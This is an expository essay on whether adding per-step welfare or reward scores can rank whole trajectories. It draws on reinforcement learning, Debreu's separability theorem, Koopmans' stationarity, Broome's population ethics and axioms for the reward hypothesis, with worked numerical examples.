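# Can Adding Up Welfare Step by Step Judge a Whole Future?

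## Per-step welfare scores, whole futures and the question of adding them

People often judge a long course of events by scoring how well people fare at each step and adding up the scores. Economists do something close to this when they compare streams of consumption, and engineers do it when they build AI systems that plan many steps ahead. But two futures can have the same total even though many people would not call them equally good. For example, one society might climb from misery to comfort over four decades while another slides from comfort to misery through the same four levels. Either the total leaves out something that matters, or those people are wrong to see a difference. Much of the dispute depends on what the scores measure and which facts about a future may influence them.

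### The terms

Most of the precise terms come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for building systems that make a series of decisions. An example would be an AI system that runs a town's water supply and makes one decision a year.

The *state* is the situation at a given step, for example that the reservoir is half full and two pumps are out of order. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "repair a pump before doing anything else". A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end, which here means everything that happens to the water supply over four years and everything the system does about it. The *history* is the part of the trajectory so far. A *per-step welfare score* is a number that estimates how well people fare during one step, such as 6 out of 10 for the townspeople's decent second year.

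A *reward function* also gives a number at each step for the system to accumulate, but the number need not measure welfare. It could count the households with running water. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest change of state. Murphy (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning* that most of the literature uses this kind. A *history-dependent reward* can depend on everything that has happened so far. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, in which a player's goal is to shear a sheep for wool. A single moment of play may not show whether the player has done it, so the designers of one system based the reward on a run of recent frames.

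A *reward model* is a reward function that engineers fit to people's judgements, usually comparisons. For example, residents watch two simulated years of the water supply and say which they would rather have lived through. The engineers then adjust the per-step numbers so that their sums over each year agree with the residents' answers as closely as possible.

The *return* is the sum of the per-step numbers along a trajectory, with later ones possibly discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies each further step's contribution once more:

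$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4$$

Rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give a return of 20 when γ is 1 and about 16.3 when γ is 0.9. In Murphy's account, discounting keeps the return finite when the steps never end and gives more weight to earlier rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This γ can also be read as a guess that the process has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step. When the number of steps is known, neither function of discounting is needed and γ can be 1. In what follows, γ is 1 unless another value is given.

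### Five futures that add up to 20

Each of these futures has four steps, with welfare scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Future | Scores | What else is true of it |
|---|---|---|
| Earned Rise | 2, 4, 6, 8 | The later gains grow out of earlier effort |
| Lucky Rise | 2, 4, 6, 8 | The gains come by chance |
| Falling | 8, 6, 4, 2 | People fare worse at every step |
| Open | 5, 5, 5, 5 | People could change course at every step |
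| Closed | 5, 5, 5, 5 | After step 1 no change of course is possible |

In Earned Rise, people might spend a hard first decade digging canals and training teachers, then benefit from the harvests and schools. In Lucky Rise, they have the same hard decade but dig nothing, and then the rains improve. The people of Open and Closed lead the same lives throughout, because nobody in Closed ever tries the locked door.

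The comparison needs two stipulations. Every score already includes how people feel about their situation, such as pride in the canals, dread of decline or the sense of being trapped. And nothing after step 4 differs between the futures. Without the second stipulation, a society at 8 and climbing could expect a better fifth step than a society at 2 and sinking, which would be a reason to prefer the rise, but adding up more steps would capture that difference. A sceptic can reply that readers never really hold these conditions in mind, and that their preference for a rise is actually a prediction about later steps. This objection is fair and applies to every pair in the table, because people who earned their gains probably know how to keep them, and people with an open door might one day use it.

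But if someone keeps both conditions in mind and still ranks the futures unequally, the ranking must depend on something other than the total. The table lists three candidates.

Earned Rise and Lucky Rise both differ from Falling in a *pattern feature*, which depends on how the welfare scores are arranged. Anyone who has the four scores in order can check for it without knowing the events behind them. Earned Rise differs from Lucky Rise in a *history feature*, which depends on how events are connected. Their scores are identical, so telling them apart requires knowing that the canals caused the harvests. Open differs from Closed in an *option feature*, which depends on what could have happened. Even a full account of events may not reveal this feature, because the same events occur in both futures and the difference concerns a course that nobody took.

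This three-way division is the reference's own way of sorting cases, and a case can fall into more than one category. An irreversible decision, for example, is part of the history and also removes an option. Naming a feature doesn't show that it matters. Someone who holds that only the amount of welfare counts can consistently say that all five futures are equally good.

Discounting does not fix the sum's problems. With γ at 0.9, the two rising futures come to 16.3, the two flat ones to 17.2 and Falling to 18.1. The return now depends on the order of the scores, but it is higher for a fall than for a rise, the opposite of what most people who value a rise would want. Earned still ties exactly with Lucky, and Open with Closed, as they will under any rule that uses only the list of scores.

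The tie has a practical form in reward models. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from human comparisons, sets out the usual assumption about how a person chooses between two stretches of behaviour A and B. If S stands for the sum of per-step numbers along each, the probability of choosing B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{S_B}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

If the welfare scores are used as the per-step numbers, the formula gives one half for every pair in the table, which describes a person who is indifferent among all five futures. If four in five raters chose Earned Rise over Falling, more data could not raise the prediction to 80 per cent while the per-step numbers stayed equal to welfare. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a training method without a reward model, reports that most work in the area assumes people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the undiscounted sum of its per-step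 numbers. It treats this assumption as a modelling flaw.

### Some per-step number, or welfare?

The claim "a sum cannot rank these futures" can mean that no per-step number has a sum that ranks them correctly, or only that the sum of per-step welfare scores does not. If summing welfare scores ranks the futures correctly, then such a number exists. But summing some other per-step number could rank them correctly even if summing welfare scores does not, and most of the confusion comes from overlooking this.

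A person might think Earned Rise better than Falling purely because of its upward direction. A sum can reproduce that ranking if each welfare score is multiplied by the number of its step. Earned Rise then scores 2, 8, 18 and 32, which makes 60, and Falling scores 8, 12, 12 and 8, which makes 40. These new scores don't measure how well people fare, since the people at step 4 of Earned Rise are at 8 on the welfare scale but that step is assigned 32. A sum can also rank Open above Closed if it adds one point for every step at which people could still change course. Open then reaches 24, while Closed, which allows a change only at step 1, reaches 21. A defender of the welfare sum might answer that having options is part of faring well, in which case the original scores were wrong. That dispute is about welfare, and no result about sums will resolve it.

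How hard it is to find a suitable number for each step depends on what information the number may use. If it may use the entire history, the task is trivial for any future of known length that can be given an overall score. In a four-step future, a designer can award nothing at steps 1 to 3 and the whole overall score at step 4. The return then equals the overall score by construction, which doesn't show whether value accumulates. The question becomes substantive when the number is restricted, above all when the reward must be Markov. Even that requirement can be loosened, because a designer can enlarge the state until it records whatever part of the past the reward needs. For example, if the state includes "these people dug canals", a Markov reward can treat Earned Rise and Lucky Rise differently.

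*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a case of this kind. A system serves two people, and a welfare function is applied to their total rewards at the end of the trajectory, with extra weight on the lower total. Say the running totals are 10 and 2, and the system can bring them to either 11 and 2 or 10 and 3. With illustrative weights of 2 on the lower total and 1 on the higher, final welfare is 15 if the system helps the person ahead and 16 if it helps the person behind, so it should help the person behind. If the totals were 2 and 10, the other action would be better, so no fixed credit for each action can get both cases right. Once the state includes the running totals, however, each action has a definite contribution to final welfare. From 10 and 2, where welfare is 14, helping the person ahead contributes 1 and helping the person behind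 contributes 2. Over the whole trajectory, these contributions add up exactly to final welfare. A sum of per-step numbers therefore ranks the trajectories correctly, even though no one could have worked out those numbers from how the two people were faring at the time.

The reward hypothesis is the bold claim that maximising the expected sum of a single per-step signal can capture all that people mean by goals and purposes. It implies that some per-step number can be added up to judge a whole future, but not that this number is welfare. Yet people in the field usually talk as if it were. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as the instantaneous utility that a person attaches to a decision, and defines social welfare as the sum of everyone's discounted rewards. This is harmless as a definition, and the paper's results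 about computing good strategies do not depend on it, but it assumes that welfare can be added up step by step.

Their own example shows how much judgement the adding can hide. Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. For a one-time payment of $1 million each, they can expand it, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. Alice discounts by a factor of 2/3 and Bob by 1/3. For Alice, expanding at once is worth 11 (in discounted millions) and never expanding is worth 9. For Bob, the figures are 2 and 4.5. So Alice prefers expanding at once and Bob prefers never expanding, even though their yearly sums are identical. The total across both owners is highest, at about 14.1, if they wait exactly two years. An agent pursuing that maximum has to count the years, because the state "not yet expanded" looks the same in year one as in year three.

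### Proposals from 2026

Companies train chatbots largely on which reply people prefer when they read it, which has prompted interest in scoring whole trajectories. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer a mode that serves users' long-term well-being, and ask developers to "evaluate trajectories rather than isolated turns". Their examples are an athlete whose training hurts but who takes pride in a personal record, and a woman in labour who may be in great pain and extremely happy at once. Both are compatible with adding scores. The athlete's pain is a low score that later scores may outweigh, so adding over a longer period can account for it. The labour example raises a difficulty within a single step, because somebody has to decide whether the score tracks the pain or the happiness before adding it to others.

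*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly. It argues that engineers who automate the sharing of buses, water or electricity should state openly what they take society to want, and it shows that judging each step can favour a different choice from judging the whole sequence. In its example, two agents must do a task twice, and the aim is to keep the largest individual burden low. Each time, either one agent does the task alone and bears a burden of 10, or they share it and bear 8 each. Judged step by step, sharing is better, because the largest burden at each step is 8 rather than 10. Judged over the whole sequence, taking turns is better, because each agent bears 10 in total rather than 16. Both versions still add burdens over time, but the paper lists this addition among the open problems and suggests that some aims "may demand more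 than just summation". For example, a planner who cares most about the worst moment would look at the maximum over steps, while a society that lets old grievances lapse would count only recent steps.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive their rule for aggregating over time from axioms. Their per-step number measures human power, roughly the range of goals people can attain, whereas the other proposals use welfare or cost. One axiom, "Momentism", requires the value of a trajectory to depend only on the sequence of these per-step values. Two trajectories with the same sequence, such as Earned Rise and Lucky Rise, must therefore tie, even if different events lie behind them. Another axiom, impatience, makes a trajectory better when a larger value moves to an earlier step, so a falling sequence beats the same values in rising order. Heitzig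 and Potham count both among their mostly standard axioms, though someone who prefers a rise to a fall would reject impatience. The full set of axioms allows only a discounted sum or a logarithmic variant of one, and Heitzig and Potham choose a variant that penalises unevenness over time.

Addition comes from a different axiom, independence. If two sequences have the same value at some step, independence requires that their ranking not depend on what that value is.

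## When the value of a sequence can be written as a sum over times

Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom is one version of a condition that economists have studied since 1960. Suppose that every future is a sequence known for certain, with no chance involved. Two sequences differ at some times and agree at all the others, and the first is at least as good as the second. Independence requires the first to remain at least as good when something else replaces the part they share. *Separable Preferences*, a set of MIT lecture notes, states the condition for every group of times E:

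$$(x_E, z) \succsim (y_E, z) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (x_E, z') \succsim (y_E, z')$$

Here x and y are two ways things could go at the times in E, z and z′ are two ways things could go at the remaining times, and ≿ means "at least as good as". A ranking that meets the condition is separable over times, which means that how it ranks what happens at some times doesn't depend on what happens at the others.

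Requiring independence for every group of times is much stronger than requiring it only for sequences that differ at a single time. Most sensible rules meet the weaker condition, because it requires little more than that higher welfare at one step is better whatever the other steps are like. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, illustrates the difference with someone looking for a flat. At £500 a month this person prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40, but at £400 prefers the beach flat. The person can still want more space and a lower rent in every case, but how much space they would give up for the beach depends on the rent. Similarly, the gain at step 2 needed to make up for a loss at step 3 might depend on step 1, and independence for every group rules this out.

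Heitzig and Potham's axiom changes only one shared step at a time, but it is equivalent to the full condition because an evaluator can replace any shared part by changing its steps one after another.

### Three rules put to the test

The plain sum passes. The shared part adds the same amount to both totals, so changing it cannot affect which total is larger.

The worst-moment rule, which ranks sequences by their lowest score, fails the condition. It treats (2, 5) and (2, 8) as equally good because both have a low of 2. If the shared first score is 9 instead, the rule ranks (9, 8) above (9, 5). Changing the shared score never reverses a ranking under this rule, but it can create a tie, which is enough to violate the condition.

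A bonus for ending higher than one began can pass or fail depending on its form. Suppose a rule adds up three scores and awards 2 extra points if the last is higher than the first. Two futures have the same first score, then one continues with 6 and 4 and the other with 4 and 5.

| Shared first step | Value if 6, 4 follow | Value if 4, 5 follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 2 = 13 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

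If the first step is at 1, both futures earn the bonus and the first continuation ranks higher. If the first step is at 4, only the second continuation earns the bonus and the ranking flips, so the rule fails. Reversals also occur when the bonus equals the size of the rise, with no penalty for a fall, so the sudden jump in the original bonus isn't the cause.

But suppose the bonus is half the difference between the last score and the first, so that it becomes a penalty when people end lower. For four steps the value is

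$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_4 - x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + \tfrac{3}{2}x_4$$

This is a weighted sum, so it satisfies independence. It ranks Earned Rise above Falling, as multiplying each score by its step number also does. A conflict with independence arises only when the value of a later gain depends on what came before it.

### From independence to a sum

Any rule that adds up one score per time satisfies independence, for the same reason that the plain sum does. The surprising part is the converse, which the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. The theorem assumes that the ranking covers every pair of sequences and contains no cycles. It also assumes that the possible levels at each time form a range without gaps, and that the ranking is continuous, so that very small changes in level never overturn a clear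 preference. Finally, at least three times must matter, in the sense that changing what happens at each of them sometimes changes the ranking. Under these assumptions, independence for every group of times holds exactly when there are scoring functions, one per time, whose sum ranks the sequences:

$$V(x_1, \dots, x_n) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n)$$

Ten steps have 1,022 groups that leave out at least one step, but not all of them need to be checked. W. M. Gorman, another economist, showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups are each separable, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts that do not overlap. For ten steps, it is therefore enough to check the nine pairs of neighbours. But Gorman's result needs the strict form of independence, and *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs counterexamples for a looser form. The worst-moment rule meets the looser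 form, because a shared part never reverses a ranking, but no sum of per-time scores reproduces it.

With only two times, the theorem fails. Holding one time fixed leaves a single time to vary, so independence places no limit on trades between times. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives the rule U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², which always rises when either level rises. It ranks (1, 1) equal to (3, 0), since both come to 3, and (3, 2) equal to (8, 1), since both come to 17. If U agreed with some sum v₁ + v₂, these ties would mean

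$$v_1(1) + v_2(1) = v_1(3) + v_2(0)$$
$$v_1(3) + v_2(2) = v_1(8) + v_2(1)$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0), so (1, 2) would have to tie with (8, 0). But U(1, 2) = 7 and U(8, 0) = 8. Two-time rankings therefore need an extra condition, *double cancellation*, which requires this kind of cancelling to work for "at least as good as" as well as for ties. Debreu showed that this condition is necessary and sufficient when there are two times.

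### What stationarity adds

Debreu's theorem allows a different scoring function at every time. The return in reinforcement learning is more uniform, because it uses one kind of number throughout and a constant discount factor. Adding a condition called *stationarity*, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans made central to the theory, narrows Debreu's sum to this more uniform form. Suppose two sequences have the same fixed number of steps and share their last step. Stationarity requires their ranking to stay the same when that step is moved to the front and everything else happens one step later.

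It works because the scoring functions in Debreu's theorem are nearly unique. Anyone who wants to replace them with others can only multiply all of them by one positive number and add a constant to each. Before the move, the first n − 1 scoring functions rank the parts that differ; after it, the last n − 1 do. Both lists represent the same ranking, so each function must be a fixed multiple of the one before it, once the zero points agree. Calling the first function u and the multiple γ gives

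$$V = u(x_1) + \gamma u(x_2) + \gamma^2 u(x_3) + \dots$$

Over a fixed number of steps, γ can be larger than 1. If u equals welfare and γ is 1.1, the two rising futures each total about 24.3, and Falling totals about 22.1.

For an endless future, Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, argued that a few simple postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired gaps in his mathematics. Their version requires independence only for the first two periods, meaning that the trade-off between today and tomorrow must not depend on what follows. Stationarity extends this to all later periods. Their theorem also requires that a sufficiently remote future make little difference to any preference, and the resulting discount factor γ is below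 1.

So the impatience comes partly from an assumption that the far future matters little. There are ways to compare endless sequences without that assumption, but they may not single out a best choice. In an example from *Separable Preferences*, a tree grows by one unit a year, and cutting it down in year T yields a benefit of 1 a year for the next T years. With γ at 0.9 the best time to cut is year 7, and with γ at 0.99 it is year 69. If the better sequence is the one that eventually has the larger running total, waiting longer is always better, so there is no best year. If only the long-run average counts, no cutting date is better than any other, because each yields a finite benefit spread over an infinite time.

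Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model, and many people's preferences violate it. These people would take £100 today over £105 tomorrow, but £105 in 11 days over £100 in 10. They can still value a sequence as a sum, provided the weights on later times do not shrink at a constant rate, so a failure of stationarity is not evidence against adding.

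### A sum of scores that are not welfare

The theorem promises a sum of some score, and that score need not be welfare. Compare the two-step futures (1, 9) and (4, 4):

| Rule | (1, 9) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 10 | 8 |
| Product of welfare | 9 | 16 |
| Sum of logarithms of welfare (base 10) | 0.95 | 1.20 |

Adding welfare ranks the uneven future higher, while multiplying it ranks the even one higher. The product rule is still additive in the logarithm of welfare, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding logarithms ranks futures exactly as multiplying welfare does. This requires every welfare score to be above zero. If the first score is 0, the product is 0 whatever follows, so (0, 5) ties with (0, 8) and independence fails as it did for the worst-moment rule.

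In the logarithmic score, moving people from 1 to 2 counts for as much as moving them from 4 to 8. Someone can accept this score and correctly say that the value of a future is a sum over times, yet deny that this value is total welfare. A defender of total welfare might respond that whichever numbers add up deserve to be called welfare. *Separability* describes a similar reply to economists who think that only the order of someone's preferences has meaning. The reply is that if preferences are separable, an additive scale is fixed except for its unit and zero. But defining welfare this way makes "welfare adds up" true by definition wherever independence holds. That leaves open whether the resulting numbers match anything we would ordinarily count as how well people fare.

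The choice of score also matters once chance enters, even between scores that rank all certain futures the same way, such as the product and its logarithm. Suppose a policy leads with equal probability to (1, 1) or (10, 10), and the alternative is (5, 5) for sure. The products are 1, 100 and 25. The gamble has an expected product of 50.5, so a planner who maximises the expected product chooses the gamble. A planner who maximises the expected base-10 logarithm of the product chooses the safe future, because its value is about 1.4 and the gamble's is 1.

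Debreu's theorem can't settle their disagreement. *The Separability Theorems* (2017) explains that the additive functions representing a ranking are all linear transforms of one another, so the logarithm and its linear transforms are the only functions that can be added over times to represent the ranking. Showing that the logarithm is also the right quantity to average over chances takes further assumptions about preferences over lotteries on whole histories.

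### Comparing differences between times

Adding welfare scores over time is justified only if the scores measure more than the order of welfare levels. Suppose an official knows only that "poor" is worse than "fair" and "fair" is worse than "good". If these levels are scored 1, 2 and 3, two fair years tie with a poor year followed by a good one. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 keep the same order but put the poor year followed by a good one far ahead.

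The official has to know how differences in welfare compare between times. The future (8, 4) has 3 more units of welfare than (5, 6) at step 1 and 2 fewer at step 2, so its total is higher, by 12 to 11. But if the scale at step 2 used units half as large, the scores there would double, and (5, 6) would have the higher total, by 17 to 16. Adding 10 to every score at step 2 would not change the ranking, since both totals would rise equally. Sums therefore need a common unit, but the zero points can differ from one time to another. When futures differ in length, the zero points matter too, because raising every score by 10 adds more to the longer future's total.

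A ranking of whole sequences can supply the common unit. We first find the fall at step 1 that exactly cancels an improvement from 4 to 5 at step 3. Starting from the lower level at step 1, we then find the next fall that cancels the same improvement. The two falls are equal in value, and repeating the procedure marks off a scale for step 1. Independence guarantees that the same falls cancel the improvement whatever happens at step 2. But the procedure already needs verdicts on whole sequences, so it can't help someone who hoped to reach those verdicts by adding. The alternative is to measure welfare at each time directly, which requires a separate reason to think that a point in one decade is worth a point in another.

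Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose a way to make scores addable. Their rule scores each individual's worst available alternative 0 and best 1, then adds the scores across individuals. A second version takes the best and worst from all possible alternatives, including those not available. They apply the approach to the well-being of a single person whose preferences conflict over time. The scaling follows from axioms, including one that treats all individuals alike. But if each time counts as an individual, a year in which the options range from slightly pleasant to slightly more pleasant gets the same 0-to-1 range as a year in which they range from agony to joy.

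### Habit, satiation and complementary goods

Becker and Boyd, who survey recursive utility as an alternative, say that sums over times dominated research on economic dynamics because they simplify the mathematics. Economists set aside whether such sums are plausible, though they have long known of counterexamples.

Habit makes what people want depend on what they had before. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for a month may want coffee tomorrow, but might have wanted tea after a month of tea. With satiation, the value of having more of something depends on how much someone has already had. *Separability* gives the example of someone who enjoys an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want one every day, so the value of wine on Friday depends on whether they drank it on Thursday. Complementary goods are worth more together than apart. Bergstrom's commuter prefers a car to a bicycle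 if she has ten gallons of petrol, but would hardly prefer it with an empty tank. Complementary goods can also come at different times, as when the petrol is last year's investment and the car is this year's.

These examples refute independence for goods and events, but they are weaker evidence against independence for welfare. If wine on Friday gives little pleasure after wine on Thursday, Friday's welfare score is low, and the sum of welfare scores reflects that. The philosopher John Broome insists on this distinction in *The value of living longer*. He calls separability of consumption "too implausible to be taken seriously", since the value of reading a book depends on one's earlier education and the value of a tetanus injection depends on when one had the last. He thinks separability of wellbeing is also false, but that it deserves an argument.

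Suppose someone prefers steadiness in the welfare scores themselves, and so ranks (2, 2, 8, 8) above (2, 8, 2, 8) and (8, 8, 2, 2) above (8, 2, 8, 2) because the first sequence in each pair has fewer swings. The sequences in each pair differ only in their middle two scores. This person thinks 2 followed by 8 is the better middle in the first pair, but 8 followed by 2 is better in the second. A sum of per-time scores would have to rank the two middles the same way in both pairs, so no such sum can capture the preference, with or without logarithms. *Separability* suggests that in such a case the list of levels has left out something the person cares about, namely constancy. That seems right, but constancy isn't located at any one time, so adding it to the list restores a sum over the things that matter without restoring a sum over times. The same difficulty faces anyone who values an upward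 slope for its own sake, and *Well-Being and Time* argues that a life's value need not equal the sum of its momentary well-being.

### Broome on valuing the world one moment at a time

Broome objects to what he calls the snapshot approach, which assumes less than addition does. It first gives the whole population a value at each time, using only what is true of people at that time. It then combines these values in any way that makes a sequence better when they are higher. Adding the values is one example, and multiplying them is another if they are all positive. Broome points out in *Population, separability, and discounting* that nobody can discount the value of each time unless each time has a value.

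He compares two worlds with the same number of people alive at every moment, all equally well off. In one, people live for two years before others replace them. In the other, they live for four. The two worlds match at every moment, so any rule based only on snapshots must rank them equally, though most people think longer lives are better. Lifetime equality raises the same problem. If one person is at level 1 and another at level 2 at every moment, we can't tell from the snapshots whether some people spend their whole lives at the lower level or everyone starts at 1 and moves up to 2.

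One could instead hold that only the amount of wellbeing at each time matters, however it is divided among lives, a view Broome calls separatism. Separatism still values an extra year of good life, but no more for someone who already exists than for a newcomer who takes their place. Broome connects it with Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity does not matter in itself, though separatism is more extreme. Someone persuaded by separatism could accept that the two worlds really are equally good. Broome allows that it might have some philosophical basis but rejects it as implausible, so his argument depends on how firmly one holds the intuition about longevity.

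A less drastic defence is to count the length of a person's life as part of their wellbeing at every moment. That handles the two-year and four-year lives, but Broome has a harder case. Imagine two worlds, each with two people alive at any moment. In the first, everyone lives two years. In the second, one of the two people has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. At every moment, the life lengths add up to four years in both worlds. But twelve years of life are shared among six people in the first world and eight in the second, so the first does better on longevity. Adding up wellbeing moment by moment hides this difference because longer-lived people are counted at more moments.

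In a later talk, Broome considers two further repairs. The philosopher Iwao Hirose's repair lowers the value of the moment of death by the years the person loses. Broome objects that this counts the loss twice, since the missing years already contribute nothing. Hirose's repair can also favour a world where people live on in misery over one where they die before the misery starts.

The other repair values each life at its total wellbeing minus a fixed amount, n. The official can subtract n when the person dies, so that every entry has a date. This gets the harder case right, because the official subtracts n six times in the first world and eight times in the second for the same twelve years. The result is a sum over times, but its entries are no longer welfare scores, because n doesn't measure how anyone fares at the moment of death. Subtracting n at birth would give the same total over complete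 lives.

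## What theorems about reward functions show

Debreu's theorem covers rankings of futures that are known for certain, and it allows a different scoring function at each time. Engineers want to give an AI system one reward function that applies at every step, and the system has to choose under uncertainty. Such a function exists only under stricter conditions than Debreu's.

### Sutton's hypothesis and five axioms

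In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that the expected sum of a single number per step can capture every goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences make it true. They consider preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to finite histories. They count one policy as better than another if it produces a better lottery at every history length beyond some point.

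Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of choice under risk. *Completeness* requires that any two lotteries be comparable, so either one is better or they are equally good. *Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. *Independence* shares its name with Debreu's condition but concerns chances instead of times. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. *Continuity* requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

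Anyone who meets these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function u, which is fixed except for its unit and zero point. A planner who maximises the expected product of welfare scores meets all four axioms, and so does one who maximises the expected logarithm, but they have different utility functions.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, about what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories A and B. The extra step must multiply the difference in utility between A and B by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, which can depend on t but not on A or B:

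$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

The axiom expresses this as indifference between two lotteries. Suppose γ(t) is 1 and A and B are equally likely. One lottery puts t before A, and the other puts t before B. In both, t has a one-half chance of happening, and they differ only in which history t delays.

Their theorem is that all five axioms hold if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) exist such that

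$$u(tA) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

The reward follows from the axioms if we set the utility of the empty history at 0 and let B be that history. The first equation then becomes u(tA) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), so r(t) is u(t). If γ(t) is always 1, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. If γ(t) is 0 for some step, nothing after that step affects the utility, as when a game ends.

This is a demanding requirement for judging long futures, because preferences about histories of one or two steps determine the rewards and discounts, which then determine every comparison between futures that last a century.

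### A bonus that breaks the fifth axiom

Let U be the sum of the welfare scores, plus 2 if the last score exceeds the first, and suppose the planner maximises the expected value of U. The planner's preferences then satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The table shows what happens when a step with a score of 2 comes before each of three two-step futures.

| Future | U | U after a first step of 2 |
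|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |

After a start at 2, both (5, 5) and (4, 4) earn the bonus, but (1, 1) does not. The gap between (5, 5) and (1, 1) therefore grows from 8 to 10, so γ would have to be 1.25, which is above the permitted range. The gap between (5, 5) and (4, 4) stays at 2, so γ would have to be 1. No single discount for the first step fits both comparisons.

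The mismatch can also reverse a choice, making what the planner should do next depend on a step that is already over. Suppose the planner can have (4, 4) for sure or a gamble with a 78 per cent chance of (5, 5) and otherwise (1, 1). The gamble has an expected U of 8.24 and the safe future has a U of 8, so the planner gambles. If a step of 2 has already happened, the gamble has an expected U of 11.8 and the safe future has a U of 12, so the planner takes the safe future.

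A ranking can meet Debreu's condition and still fail this one. Multiplying each score by its step number gives a weighted sum, which is separable over times. Under that rule, (5, 5) beats (1, 1) by 12, and by 20 after a first step of 2. But (1, 5) beats (5, 1) by 4 with or without that first step. A Markov reward can't depend on whether a score of 5 comes at step 2 or step 3 unless the state includes the step number, in which case the reward can be the score times that number.

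### Turning any overall score into a sum

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough by themselves if the reward may depend on history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step t after history h as the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t;h) = U(ht) - U(h)$$

If h₁, h₂ and so on are the successive histories and the empty history has utility 0, the rewards add up to

$$[U(h_1) - 0] + [U(h_2) - U(h_1)] + \dots + [U(h_n) - U(h_{n-1})] = U(h_n)$$

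Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel and only the overall score, U, remains. Since the return equals U for every history, the expected return equals the expected U for every lottery.

| Future | Welfare scores | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned Rise and Lucky Rise | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 6, 6, 8 | 22 |
| Falling | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 |
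| Open and Closed | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| A rise that collapses | 2, 4, 1 | 2, 6, −1 | 7 |

The sum now ranks a rise above a fall, as this planner wants, but the rewards it adds up no longer measure welfare. Welfare is 4 both at step 2 of the two Rise futures and at step 3 of Falling, yet the reward is 6 in the Rise futures, because that step also earns the bonus, and 4 in Falling. In the rise that collapses, the last reward is −1 although nobody's welfare is below zero, because the step adds 1 for welfare and takes back the 2-point bonus for the earlier rise.

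*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward numbers as a kind of syntax whose meaning comes from the preferences they represent. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The view fits this case, because the rewards here can't be read as welfare. Reading them that way would imply that people at the same level in two futures fare differently because of what happened to them earlier, but the scores are stipulated to include how people feel about their past.

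The construction also needs a value for every unfinished history. Bowling and colleagues have these values because they assume preferences over histories of every length. Someone who thinks a future can't be judged until it is over would have no U for the first two steps, and would have to put the whole reward at the end.

### How much the state has to remember

A history-dependent reward becomes Markov once the state includes the past information the reward depends on. The reward at each step is the change in U, so it is enough for the state to include the current value of U and how the next step would change it.

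For the rising bonus, the state only has to include the first score and whether the history currently holds the bonus. The reward for a new step is its welfare score, plus 2 if that score exceeds the first one, minus 2 if the history already holds the bonus. In the rise that collapses, the last step gets 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The reward function now depends only on the current state and the new step, and it gives the same numbers as before.

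Remembering the entire history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are about 2.4 billion before the tenth step. Remembering only the first score and a yes-or-no entry for the bonus leaves at most 22 combinations. An agent can learn from experience what to do in 22 situations, but it will never see most of the 2.4 billion, so it would have to generalise from the few it does see. In practice, how much memory a preference requires therefore matters more than whether some amount of memory would be enough. Engineers can keep the shorter record in a reward machine, a small automaton that updates as events occur.

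Adding memory doesn't refute the theorem, because it changes which steps count as the same. If the record shows whether people started at 2 or at 7, a step at 5 that would otherwise be the same in both cases becomes two different steps, which can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues expect that a variant of temporal γ-indifference would cover such cases if it applied only to sequences whose records fit together.

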